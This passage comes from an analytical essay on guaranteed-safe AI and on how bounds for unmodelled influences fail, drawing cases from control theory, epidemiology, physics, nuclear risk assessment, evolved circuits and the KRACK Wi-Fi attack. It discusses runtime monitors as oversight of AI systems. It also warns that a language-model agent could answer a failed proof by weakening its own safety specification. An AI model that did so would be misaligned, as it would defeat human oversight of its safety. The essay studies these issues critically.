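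This monitor catches the leak, even though the specification doesn't mention groundwater, because it compares the whole prediction with the reading, not just the part that matters for overflow. This is an advantage over a proof. However, draining 6 units a step doesn't stop the leak, and if the old pipe added 1 unit a step, that inflow would cancel out the leak and the reading would look normal.

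### Where the fallback fails

Catching departures from the model during operation helps only if the unmodelled influence changes something the sensors measure, the change shows up early enough to act on, and there is still a safe action to switch to.

The proof that the fallback is safe usually relies on the same model as everything else. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), a later ModelPlex paper on systems with incomplete sensor information, claims that the monitors detect violations at the earliest possible point, so that the system "would be recoverable in the model" if the fallback stepped in at once. But the violation means that the model is wrong. Suppose the tank's outlet is blocked and the old pipe adds 2 units a step. At 94.9 the controller closes the inlet and tries to drain 3. The level rises to 96.9 instead of falling or staying level,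 and the monitor switches to the fallback. The fallback tries to drain 6 through the same blocked outlet, and the tank overflows two steps later. A fallback with its own outlet would have worked. In general, a fallback is more reliable the less it depends on the parts of the model that might be wrong.

Detecting a mismatch also doesn't show what caused it. Zou gives the example of a self-driving car validated under certain conditions. If visibility deteriorates, the car's systems have to detect the change and work out what it means for safe driving. Pulling over is usually a good response to fog but may be a bad one to failing brakes on a hill.

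A fallback can't correct some actions. A controller can close a valve, but it can't recall a message that someone has already read and acted on. Monitoring is therefore much better suited to an AI system that runs an electricity grid, where operators can hand control to a conventional program, than to one that gives advice.

### Whether a guarantee needs a monitor

In his reply to Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". If the proof shows that the system is safe, monitoring should have nothing to detect, so planning to monitor suggests that the advocates don't trust the proof.

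The safety guarantee is conditional on the model covering everything the real system does, and the monitor tests that condition during operation. Using a monitor therefore doesn't cast doubt on the guarantee, just as fitting a fuse doesn't cast doubt on an electrician's certificate that a cable is safe up to 30 amps.

The monitor also makes the conclusion more useful. Ladkin's technique of adding "or the hardware has failed" to a specification didn't work well for omitted variables, because nobody could tell whether something outside the model had interfered. With the monitor, the engineer can prove that either the monitor has switched or the level is below 98, and an operator can see whether the monitor has switched. The proof still assumes that the sensor is accurate and the monitor works.

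The logical objection therefore fails, but Hatfield-Dodds has a point about the word "guarantee". People who hear that an AI system has a safety guarantee are unlikely to realize that it is conditional, and the original proof gives them no assurance after the monitor switches. In the same discussion, a researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI agreed that the name is a misnomer if the approach is meant as some layers of protection among several.

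### Revising the model after a mismatch

Two proposals from 2026 would do more than switch to a fallback. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) proposes that a system's world model should expose its own limits. It considers a car about to turn left across traffic with its view of a possible pedestrian blocked. The road is most likely clear, but the possible pedestrian matters more to the decision. The car can turn, change its timing, creep forward to see better, wait, or abandon the turn. Creeping forward improves on a monitor that only compares and switches, because it can reveal a hidden influence before that influence does harm.

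Before acting, the system would check whether its observations are recent, whether the model applies to the situation, whether the evidence supports its limits on risk, and whether a backup is available. Ma and colleagues accept that a hazard outside the hypotheses the model can represent "cannot be recovered by better calibration", meaning that more accurate probabilities won't help. Their checks have the same problem, since they could test whether the drain is working but not whether there is a second inflow, unless someone has thought of one. Their proposal is still a conceptual framework.

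Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that the model keep changing. In his example, a warehouse delivery agent trained in the main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the agent has never seen the forklifts that use that route. He wants the verifier to mark the shortcut as uncertified because the agent has so little data about it. This could prevent a collision that an ordinary monitor would detect only as it happened. He also suggests keeping a set of models that fit the data, and accepting a change of behaviour only if it is provably an improvement under all of them.

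When the agent meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a new world model as a program in a formal language. A verifier would check the program against the specification and report counterexamples, and the language model would revise it. The agent would then act on the new model, collect more data and repeat the process. Delgrange warns that verification may be too slow for this loop and that errors may grow as the model or the specification drifts.

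The loop would help with the blocked corridor, because the agent has run into it. But the verifier compares the new program with the specification, not with the warehouse, so the program can still omit anything the agent hasn't encountered. More seriously, the language model may also rewrite the specification. If the verifier rejects a plan because it passes too close to a worker, the language model could get a proof either by planning a different route or by reducing the required distance. Unless a person has to approve changes to the specification, the agent could respond to a mismatch by proving something weaker.

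## Can the size of an unmodelled influence be known?

A disturbance bound, a probability that the model is wrong and a runtime monitor all require the engineer to set a number before the system starts. Each number is an assumed limit on the effect of things the engineer may be unable to name. Ammann thinks people can often justify such limits, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts it, at least for the open settings where people use most AI systems.

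People in several fields have set limits of this kind for decades, with very different results. Control engineers put a limit on the size of the dynamics missing from their models, and epidemiologists calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to mislead them. Physicists publish error bars that allow for faults in their instruments, and nuclear regulators have to allow for accidents that the risk model leaves out.

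### Bounding the dynamics a model leaves out

A model of a motor or an aircraft wing usually describes slow movements well and fast ones badly. A metal arm bends and rings when it moves quickly, and an amplifier takes a moment to respond, but engineers leave out such effects, which they call unmodelled dynamics, to keep the model simple. Unlike the old pipe, which adds water whatever the controller does, unmodelled dynamics depend on the controller's actions, so control engineers limit their size with a ratio instead of in fixed units.

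The gain of a system is the largest ratio of output size to input size that any input signal can produce. The size of a signal is the square root of the integral of its square.

The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, concerns two systems that feed into each other. If the product of their gains, γ₁ × γ₂, is less than 1, the loop is stable, meaning that finite disturbances from outside produce only finite signals inside.

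The proof is short. Let e₁ and e₂ be the inputs to the two systems, and d₁ and d₂ the disturbances from outside. Each system's input is the other's output plus a disturbance, so

‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖e₂‖ and ‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖d₂‖ + γ₁‖e₁‖.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖d₂‖) ÷ (1 − γ₁γ₂).

The right-hand side is finite if the product of the gains is below 1. A signal that goes round the loop comes back smaller each time, so it dies away like an echo. (A careful proof applies these steps to the signals up to a finite time and then lets that time grow.)

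To apply the theorem to a machine, the engineer treats the controller and the model as one system and the model's relative error as the other. The relative error is the fraction by which the real machine's response differs from the predicted one. The engineer needs to know only a limit on the error's gain, not what causes the error.

Engineers measure a bound on the size of an unmodelled influence by feeding a sine wave into the real machine, waiting for the response to settle, and recording how much the machine amplified and delayed the wave. They repeat this at many frequencies, and ideally with different loads, temperatures and copies of the machine. At each frequency they compare the response with the model's prediction, and then they draw a curve somewhat above all the errors they found, which serves as the bound. The bound may not hold if the error rises sharply between the tested frequencies,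 as can happen with a lightly damped structure that resonates in a narrow band.

A plant from Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, shows how well this can work. (In control engineering, a plant is whatever the controller controls.) The model is

2/(s + 1),

where s stands for the rate of change, so this is shorthand for dy/dt + y = 2u, with u the input and y the output. The real plant is

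2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The extra factor is a fast, heavily damped lag that settles in a fraction of a second. The model's relative error is about 13% at 1 radian per second (about one cycle every six seconds), 85% at 8 and 113% at 16.1. It does not exceed 120% at any frequency.

Suppose a fixed controller applies negative feedback of strength K. The gain of the known part of the loop is 2K/(1 + 2K). With K at 0.65 this is about 0.57, and 0.57 × 1.2 is about 0.68, which is below 1, so the theorem proves that the loop is stable. The same proof covers any other missing dynamics with an error below 120%. It works for any K below 2.5, but the real loop is stable until K reaches about 17, so a single limit for all frequencies excludes most of the usable range. A limit that follows the measured curve recovers nearly all of it. The first-order model alone wrongly predicts stability for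 every positive K.

### A controller that outgrows its bound

The controller above keeps K fixed. An adaptive controller changes its own settings as it runs to cope with a plant whose exact properties are unknown. In the late 1970s several researchers proved such controllers stable, but only for plants that satisfied certain assumptions. *Adaptive Control*, a 2024 text, calls this the "ideal case", in which the true plant belongs to the set of models the designer considered. It also cites examples in which unmodelled dynamics or particular disturbances made adaptive controllers unstable.

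The best known of these examples came from Rohrs and colleagues, who used the plant above, which the adaptive controller's stability proof treats as first-order. The controller compared the plant's output with that of a reference model, which defined how the plant ought to behave, and adjusted two settings to reduce the difference. One was the feedback strength, which started at 0.65, and the other scaled the command. With both settings fixed at their starting values, the loop is stable. Rohrs and colleagues then let the settings adapt and tried several inputs.

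| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output appears to settle, then instability |
| 0 | Constant, 3 | Output settles for a long time, then instability |

The real plant delays a wave of frequency 16.1 by half a cycle, so a correction at that frequency pushes in the same direction as the error and makes it grow. At 8 the delay is less than half a cycle, and the same controller gave no trouble even with a slightly larger sine wave in its command.

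The slower failures have a different cause. The controller changes each setting at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by a measured signal. Suppose the error is a sin(ωt + φ) and the signal contains c sin ωt. Their product averages ½ac cos φ, so the setting drifts at a rate proportional to that average, on top of a harmless oscillation. A small, steady error therefore produces a change that grows without limit. In terms of the small-gain theorem, the adaptive part of the controller has infinite gain, so no bound on the missing dynamics, however tight, can bring the product of the two gains below 1.

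The earlier proofs had avoided this obstacle by relying on phase instead of gain. They needed the controlled plant never to delay a wave by more than a quarter of a cycle, which follows if the designer knows exactly how many stages of lag the plant has. Rohrs and colleagues objected that engineers do not know this. Models of physical systems are very inaccurate about phase at high frequencies, where engineers have only a bound on the gain, not the limit on phase that the proofs needed.

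The drift happens with a sinusoidal disturbance of any frequency and size. Rohrs and colleagues say that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long. Reducing the disturbance therefore only delays the failure, whereas the tank with an inflow below 3 units is safe forever. An engineer who watched only the output would see nothing alarming until late in the run, because the drift is in the controller's settings. The limits on the disturbance and on the missing dynamics held throughout, but the controller moved its own settings to values at which those limits were no longer enough to keep the system stable.

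Karl Johan Åström, a control theorist who wrote a commentary published with the 1985 article, thought that infinite gain was only part of the explanation. A constant command contains only enough information to determine one setting, so a controller with two can settle anywhere along a curve of equally good pairs, and disturbances push it along that curve. He recommended using a command that varies slowly, and strongly enough to determine both settings, or stopping adaptation when the data are uninformative. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues agreed that richer commands could help but didn't think they would solve the problem, since the destabilising inputs they had used passed the usual test of richness. They recommended adaptive controllers only where a backup controller or another safety net could guarantee stability.

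Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues later proved, in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), that if the controller's settings must stay within fixed limits, all signals remain bounded for a class of missing dynamics that includes the Rohrs plant, whatever the command. This makes the bound useful again, but choosing the limits requires some idea of where the real plant becomes unstable, which for this plant is determined by the extra lag.

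### How strong a hidden cause of cancer would have to be

Epidemiologists usually can't experiment on the causes they study, as engineers do when they feed a system sine waves of varying frequency. By the late 1950s several studies had found that smokers got lung cancer about ten times as often as nonsmokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might both make people want to smoke and make them prone to cancer. Such a gene would be a confounder, an omitted variable that affects the disease and is more common among people exposed to the suspected cause.

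In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that a gene could explain the figures only if it were very unevenly distributed. Suppose a proportion p₁ of smokers and p₀ of nonsmokers carry it, that it multiplies the risk of cancer by g, and that smoking does nothing. The risk for smokers divided by the risk for nonsmokers is then

(1 + p₁(g − 1)) ÷ (1 + p₀(g − 1)).

If p₁ is larger than p₀, this ratio cannot exceed p₁/p₀, however large g is. To make smokers' risk nine times that of nonsmokers, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If half of smokers carried it, no more than about 6% of nonsmokers could.

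This argument uses only the gene's distribution. In 2016 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding extended it to cover both links. If a confounder is at most x times as common among exposed people, and multiplies the risk by at most y, then on its own it can produce an apparent risk ratio of at most

xy ÷ (x + y − 1).

Setting x equal to y and solving for x gives the E-value, the smallest strength that both links need if together they are to explain an observed risk ratio RR:

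E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn's data from 1958 gave a risk ratio of 10.73 for smoking and lung cancer. The E-value is therefore 10.73 + √(10.73 × 9.73), or about 20.9. To explain the whole association, a hidden gene would have to be about 21 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and raise the risk of lung cancer about 21-fold. If it raised the risk 100-fold, it would still have to be about 12 times as common among smokers. For a risk ratio below 1, researchers calculate the E-value from its inverse, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains.

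An E-value measures tolerance, so it corresponds to the 3 units a step that the tank can absorb, not to the amount the old pipe delivers. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* takes a high E-value to suggest that a result is more likely to be causal. This is reasonable only if we also believe that very strong confounders are rare. Nobody had found a gene nearly strong enough to explain the smoking figures, and that belief has held up well.

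In 2020 Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett suggested supporting such beliefs by comparing the omitted variable with variables that researchers have measured. Their example used a survey of refugees from Darfur to study whether being injured in attacks on their villages had made people more or less willing to make peace. Injured people were slightly more willing, by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cinelli and Hazlett argued that the violence within a village was largely indiscriminate, except that the attackers targeted women, which made gender a natural benchmark. They calculated that an omitted variable three times as strongly linked as gender to both injury and attitudes would still leave an estimate of about 0.03.

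They also defined a robustness value, the share of the remaining variation in both exposure and outcome that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. In the Darfur survey it was about 14%. Like the E-value, it measures how much confounding the result could withstand, but the benchmark gives readers something familiar to compare it with.

The comparison assumes that researchers have measured the variables that matter most. In Darfur, that assumption rests on knowledge of how the attacks happened. Without it, the measured variables may be the ones that were easy to record. Rain and condensation might each add less than a tenth of a unit to the tank, and an engineer who had measured both could still miss a pipe behind the wall that adds 12 units.

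### Hormone therapy and heart disease

For years, observational studies suggested that women who took hormones after the menopause had fewer heart attacks. A 2000 analysis of the Nurses' Health Study, a large American study that followed nurses for decades, put the risk of major coronary events among current users at 0.61 times that of women who had never used hormones. The analysis adjusted for smoking, weight and other known risk factors.

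The Women's Health Initiative then tested a common combination of hormones in a randomised trial of 16,608 women. Random assignment balances omitted variables between the groups, apart from chance differences, without anyone having to list them. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in 2002, after about five years, and reported that coronary heart disease was 29% more common among the women who took hormones.

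The E-value for 0.61 is about 2.7. A careful reader in 2000 could have seen that a moderately strong confounder could explain the benefit, whereas the smoking result would have needed one about eight times as strong. Explaining the whole gap between the two hormone results requires a stronger confounder than explaining the benefit alone, because the ratio of 1.29 to 0.61 is 2.11, which gives an E-value of about 3.6.

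Researchers still disagree about how much of the gap was confounding. A 2002 review by Linda Humphrey and colleagues found that the apparent protection disappeared in studies that adjusted for socioeconomic status, which suggests that richer, healthier women were more likely to take hormones. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and colleagues gave another explanation, that comparing current users with never-users had left out women who started hormones, had a heart attack soon afterwards and stopped. They reanalysed the nurses' data as if it came from a trial, comparing women who started hormones with similar women who did not. Those who started had a 42% higher risk in the first two years, although this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, and about a 4% lower risk over the whole period.

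If Hernán and colleagues are right, much of the error came from how the original researchers chose the groups. The E-value doesn't cover such errors, because it limits what a confounder could do only on the assumption that nothing else is wrong. The women in the trial were also mostly well past menopause, while those in the observational studies tended to start treatment earlier, so some of the disagreement may be a real difference in effect.

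### Error bars in physics

Physicists have a better opportunity to check their bounds, because they keep measuring the same quantities more precisely. They report a measured constant with an uncertainty, part of which allows for systematic errors, such as a poorly calibrated instrument or an unnoticed temperature effect. Repeating a measurement with the same apparatus doesn't reveal these errors, so the physicist has to judge their size.

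Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined historical measurements of physical constants and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small. For 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties, the later value fell outside the stated 98% interval. That is about 21 estimates, when about 6 would be expected. In seven other sets of between 14 and 40 estimates, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. They compared this with the overconfidence that psychologists find when they ask people to judge their own uncertainty.

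The later values aren't certain either, but they are usually precise enough to show how far off the earlier ones were.

This record offers a way to correct experts' estimates, although it might also seem to support the sceptics, because careful experts in a mature science underestimated influences they had not identified. If errors follow a bell curve, 98% intervals that miss the true value 7% of the time are too narrow by a factor of about 1.3. The factor is about 1.6 if they miss 14% of the time, and about 4 if they miss 57% of the time. A physicist who knew the record for a particular type of measurement could widen a new interval accordingly, without discovering what was wrong with the apparatus. But it is hard to decide which record applies, and the right factor could be 1.3 or 4. Widening also works less well if errors are usually small and occasionally enormous.

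Physicists continue to produce such a record. Raymond Birge began adjusting the physical constants together in 1929. An adjustment combines the best measurements of the time into one consistent set of recommended values (Grégis 2019, *Assessing accuracy in measurement*). Scientists now make one every four years, according to *The Constants They Are A Changin'*, from the American standards institute NIST. Each new adjustment provides a test of the uncertainties given in the previous one.

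### Accidents missing from the risk model

Nuclear engineers cannot wait for a better measurement, because the events they want to predict are very rare. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first attempt to calculate the overall risk from a power reactor. His team listed events that could start an accident, followed each through the failures that might come next, and combined the probabilities. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

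*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a history from the American Nuclear Society, recounts that the regulator Stephen Hanauer asked before the study began, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics faulted the published study for incomplete data and flawed calculations, among other things. In July 1977 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis.

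In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the method but not the confidence with which Rasmussen's team had used it. They accepted that no list of accident sequences could be complete in a mathematical sense, and wanted reasonable assurance that the missing ones contributed little. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think the study overstated or understated the risk, but "were sure that they [Rasmussen's team] greatly understated the uncertainty".

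In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and, according to a passage quoted by the antinuclear group WISE International, said it did not regard the overall estimate as reliable. About ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water. Risk models of that period covered operators who failed to do something necessary, but generally not operators who misunderstood the situation and deliberately did something that made it worse.

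American guidance now calls this gap completeness uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from uncertainty about the numbers in a risk model and about how to model a particular process. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the method that Rasmussen's team introduced.) Completeness uncertainty comes from risks that the model leaves out. These include unknown risks as well as known ones, such as earthquakes at a plant whose owner has no earthquake model, accidents while the reactor is shut down, or the effects of ageing and of poor management.

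Plant owners can deal with a known omission by adding it to the model or by a bounding analysis, which uses pessimistic assumptions to show that the omission adds little risk. Drouin and colleagues say that these methods work only for omissions known to exist. For unknown ones they turn to other methods, such as safety margins, and recommend monitoring plants and correcting problems as they appear. In its 1995 policy statement, the NRC had similarly told its staff to use risk calculations alongside defence in depth, the practice of having several independent barriers.

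A safety margin is extra capacity beyond what the calculation requires, like the 5 units between the tank's proven limit of 95 and its brim. It absorbs any influence on the same quantity, up to its size, so no one has to list the possible causes. But someone still has to choose the size. The operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, and the one that struck on 11 March 2011 was about 14 metres high. Multiple barriers help if they fail independently, but the water disabled most of the plant's backup generators together, along with much of the equipment that distributed their power.

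### Four sources for a bound

People can sometimes know the size of an influence without knowing what it is. Whether they can depends on where the limit on its size comes from, and each source fails under different conditions.

Physical law gives the firmest limits. Suppose the old pipe runs down from a reservoir whose surface is 20 metres above the tank. By conservation of energy, water can't leave the pipe faster than about 20 metres a second unless a pump pushes it. A 20-square-centimetre opening therefore delivers at most about 40 litres a second, whatever else happens upstream. But someone has to measure every opening, and the limit no longer holds if a builder drills a new one. Laws may also limit the wrong quantity, as Rohrs and colleagues complained about gain and phase. For many influences, including persuasion and bad management, no relevant law exists.

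Past residuals, the differences between a model's predictions and what happened, can help estimate the size of an unmodelled influence without a theory of its cause. If every ordering of the residuals is equally likely, the chance that the next one will be larger than all of the previous 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,001. A log of past steps can also help set an upper limit on ε, the chance that the model is wrong at a given step. The chance of n steps without an error, (1 − ε)ⁿ, falls to 5% when n is about 3/ε, so an engineer who has seen about 3 million steps without an error can be reasonably confident that ε is at most one in a million. At one step a second, 3 million steps take about 35 days.

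This bound is the best answer to the claim that nobody can measure what they haven't thought of. It fails if future conditions differ from those in the log, as when a pipe flows only after rain and the log covers only dry weather. It also fails if the system moves itself into new conditions, as the Rohrs controller did, or searches for them. Even when it holds, it limits how often future values will exceed the largest one in the log, but not by how much.

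Measured variables can't show how large an omitted variable's influence is if the omitted variable is unlike them. The comparison works best when researchers know how people came to be exposed, and so can say which variable should matter most. Hormone users, however, chose their treatment for many reasons that researchers had not recorded.

Counts of past surprises can correct overconfidence even when nobody can explain the surprises, but only if there are many comparable cases. There have been too few nuclear accidents for this. By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and three major accidents had melted cores, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At Rasmussen's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect about 0.7 such accidents in that time. Three or more would happen by chance about 4% of the time, which casts some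 doubt on his estimate. But his team studied two American reactors, and the reactor at Chernobyl had a very different design. Supporting his rate with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or about 136 years with 440 reactors running.

### A record of stated bounds

None of these cases settles the dispute about formal safety models, because they come from systems that people picked for other reasons. In a better test, someone would record each bound when an engineer states it, along with the conditions it covers, the period it applies to, the probability that it will fail and the source of the number. Later, someone would record whether the real influence exceeded the bound, by how much, and whether the cause was a listed variable outside its range or an omitted one. The record would have to include the bounds that held, because a failure rate cannot be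 calculated from a list of famous failures.

Such a record need not be enormous for modest claims. Suppose engineers state 200 bounds with a 2% chance of failure each. If they are right, about 4 will fail, and 9 or more will fail only about 2% of the time. If the real rate is 7%, as it was for the particle measurements, 9 or more will fail about 94% of the time. For claims of one in a million, failures would be too rare to count, and engineers would have to count smaller departures instead. Since the Lewis review, the NRC has done something like this by tracking precursors, which are events that removed some of a plant's protection without damaging the core.

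If bounds from a particular source failed about as often as stated, year after year and in new applications, engineers could reasonably use that source in a proof about a new system. If the failure rate were higher but steady, they could widen the bounds. In either case, Ammann and Dalrymple would have a good answer to Hatfield-Dodds. If the rate varied greatly from one application to the next, or a few omitted variables exceeded their bounds by a factor of 100, widening would not help, and Hatfield-Dodds's scepticism would be justified outside the domains where the bounds come mostly from physical law.

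ARIA's cybersecurity projects could begin such a record, since an independent team will regularly attack what the other teams have verified. Each successful attack would show which assumption failed. The record would be a useful test of bounds only if the projects wrote down in advance how often they expected the attackers to succeed.

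## Does a system that searches find the channels a model omits?

A bound measured in ordinary use, like a count of past surprises, reflects only the conditions that happened to occur. An attacker chooses the conditions, and so does an optimiser, a program that scores many plans and picks the best. An omission that shows up once in a million steps of ordinary use might show up far more often when an attacker or optimiser is searching. If powerful AI systems find and exploit almost every flaw, as Omohundro expects, a failure rate from ordinary use doesn't apply to them.

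### What a search does to a model's errors

Suppose a planner has 1,000 schedules for filling and draining the tank, and each would actually bring the water to a peak of 95. The model's prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 unit, so its predictions are right on average. But the planner picks the schedule with the lowest predicted peak, and that prediction is on average about 91.8, which is about 3.2 standard deviations too low.

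To get this number, let Φ(z) be the probability that a single error is below z, and φ(z) the height of the bell curve at z. The largest of N independent errors is below z with probability Φ(z)ᴺ, so its expected value is the integral over all z of

z × N × φ(z) × Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹.

| Plans compared | Expected error of the plan that looks best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
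| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

This doesn't require any bad intentions. The planner only compares predictions, and the comparison favours the plans that the model is too optimistic about.

Real plans differ in quality, which weakens the effect. If the true peaks vary as much as the model's errors do, the schedule that looks best out of 1,000 has an expected error of about 2.3 standard deviations, and its true peak is also about 2.3 standard deviations better than average. Searching with an imperfect model is still better than picking at random, but the result is worse than the model predicts.

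Normal errors are rarely very large, but an omitted variable can cause a large error in just the plans that a search prefers. Suppose the old pipe enters the tank at a height of 20, with pressure so low that water flows in only while the level is below 20. In ordinary use the level stays between 50 and 95, so the log shows no unlisted inflow. Someone then asks a planner for the largest single delivery the tank can take. The model allows a larger delivery when the tank is emptier, so the planner drains the tank to 10 and orders 85 units, for a predicted peak of 95. The pipe raises the level to 20 before the delivery arrives, and the delivery then raises it to 105. The planner's model omits the pipe, but draining the tank both improves the plan's score and starts the pipe flowing.

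### Why a bound survives selection and an average does not

If the real peak is at most 3 units above the predicted one for every schedule, this is true of the chosen schedule whether someone chose it at random or an enemy chose it to do as much damage as possible. For the same reason, the proof that the tank tolerates up to 3 units of unlisted inflow doesn't need any assumption about who controls the inflow.

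A low average error rate does not protect a system that searches for the best-looking schedule. Suppose the model badly underestimates the peak of one schedule in every 1,000, so that these schedules look better than all the others. An operator who picks one schedule a day without using the predictions picks a bad one about once in 1,000 days. A planner that draws 1,000 schedules at random and takes the best-looking one picks a bad schedule with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 10,000 schedules, the probability is above 99.99%. The measured error rate of 0.1% is correct, but it applies only to schedules chosen without using the predictions.

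An engineer who knows how many plans the search compares can allow for this. If each plan has a probability of at most ε of hiding a serious error, the probability that at least one of N plans does is at most N × ε. If ε is one in a million, this upper bound is 0.1% for 1,000 plans. For a billion plans it is 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

A bound also has to hold for every plan the search can reach. The log in the pipe example supports a bound only for levels between 50 and 95, so the engineer could accept smaller deliveries and forbid the planner to go below 50. This works because the pipe starts flowing at a certain level, and the model includes the level. If the pipe flowed only when a neighbour opened a valve that the model omits, the engineer couldn't write a rule to exclude it.

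### Circuits that used their surroundings

The planner in these examples scores its plans inside a model. A search that tests candidates in the real world can find channels the model omits, because an influence can improve a candidate's score even if nobody has represented it. The clearest demonstrations come from electronic circuits that researchers evolved by trial and selection.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells on a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell computed and how it connected to its neighbours. Starting with 50 random strings, the computer loaded each one into the real chip, played five bursts of each tone, and scored how far the average output voltage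 differed between the two. Higher-scoring strings had more offspring, with some random changes. The circuit had no clock, and each cell passed on a signal in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times shorter than the periods of the waves the circuit had to time.

After 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials over two to three weeks, the best circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson then held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without making the circuit worse. Some of the 32 cells he had to leave alone had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these constant badly damaged performance, although no other cell used its output. He thought such cells probably affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

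A wiring diagram is a closed list of connections and doesn't show either effect. Before the test, Thompson had ruled out every cell that, according to the diagram, could not affect the output, including the cells in question. A proof based on the diagram would have contained the same error.

The circuit depended on conditions during the search. It worked perfectly over the roughly 10°C range it had been exposed to, but made errors at 23.5°C and 43°C. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. He proposed testing each future candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This is a sensible defence because chips from separate batches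 differ in many ways that nobody has to list, but it can't help with an influence that is the same for all ten.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, using ten transistors joined by programmable switches. Oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, so the score also rewarded a large output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, apparently because they amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Tracks on the printed circuit board acted as an aerial, and the signal was steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score.

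The radio arose largely because the score was badly designed, but other circuits from the same laboratory did what the score was meant to reward and still relied on things nobody had planned. Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits stopped working when somebody disconnected the oscilloscope measuring them, because they were using it as a path to ground.

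Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, because an experimenter simulates only the influences they consider relevant. They also simulated their oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, and the simulated versions didn't oscillate. A search confined to a model can still choose a plan that sets off an omitted influence, as the tank planner did. But unlike an AI system that can try things out on real machines, it can't learn to use that influence on purpose.

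### The Wi-Fi proof

Evolved circuits had no proofs attached, but WPA2, the security protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, did. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake:

1. The router sends a random number.
2. The laptop sends back a random number of its own, and each side combines both numbers with a shared secret to get the session key.
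3. The router sends a second key, for messages addressed to the whole network.
4. The laptop confirms that it has received the second key.

The laptop then installs the session key, which means it starts using the key to encrypt data. It numbers its packets from 0 and uses each packet's number as a nonce, short for "number used once", in the encryption.

According to the blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved in 2005 that, under various assumptions, the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker alters and replays messages. The post says the proof seems correct. Other researchers had proved that the encryption is highly secure as long as nonces never repeat.

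In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, which describes an attack that makes Wi-Fi packet numbers repeat. The attacker gets between a laptop and a router and blocks message 4 of the handshake that sets up the encryption key. The router treats message 3 as lost and sends it again. The laptop then installs the same key a second time and restarts its packet numbering from 0, so new packets reuse old numbers.

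The encryption generates a string of bits from only the key and the nonce, then flips each bit of the packet where the string has a 1. If the string is 0110 for two packets, 1010 becomes 1100 and 0011 becomes 0101. The encrypted packets differ in the first and last places, so an eavesdropper knows that the originals differ there too. If the eavesdropper can guess that the first packet was 1010, as is often possible with routine network traffic, they can flip its first and last bits to get the second packet, 0011.

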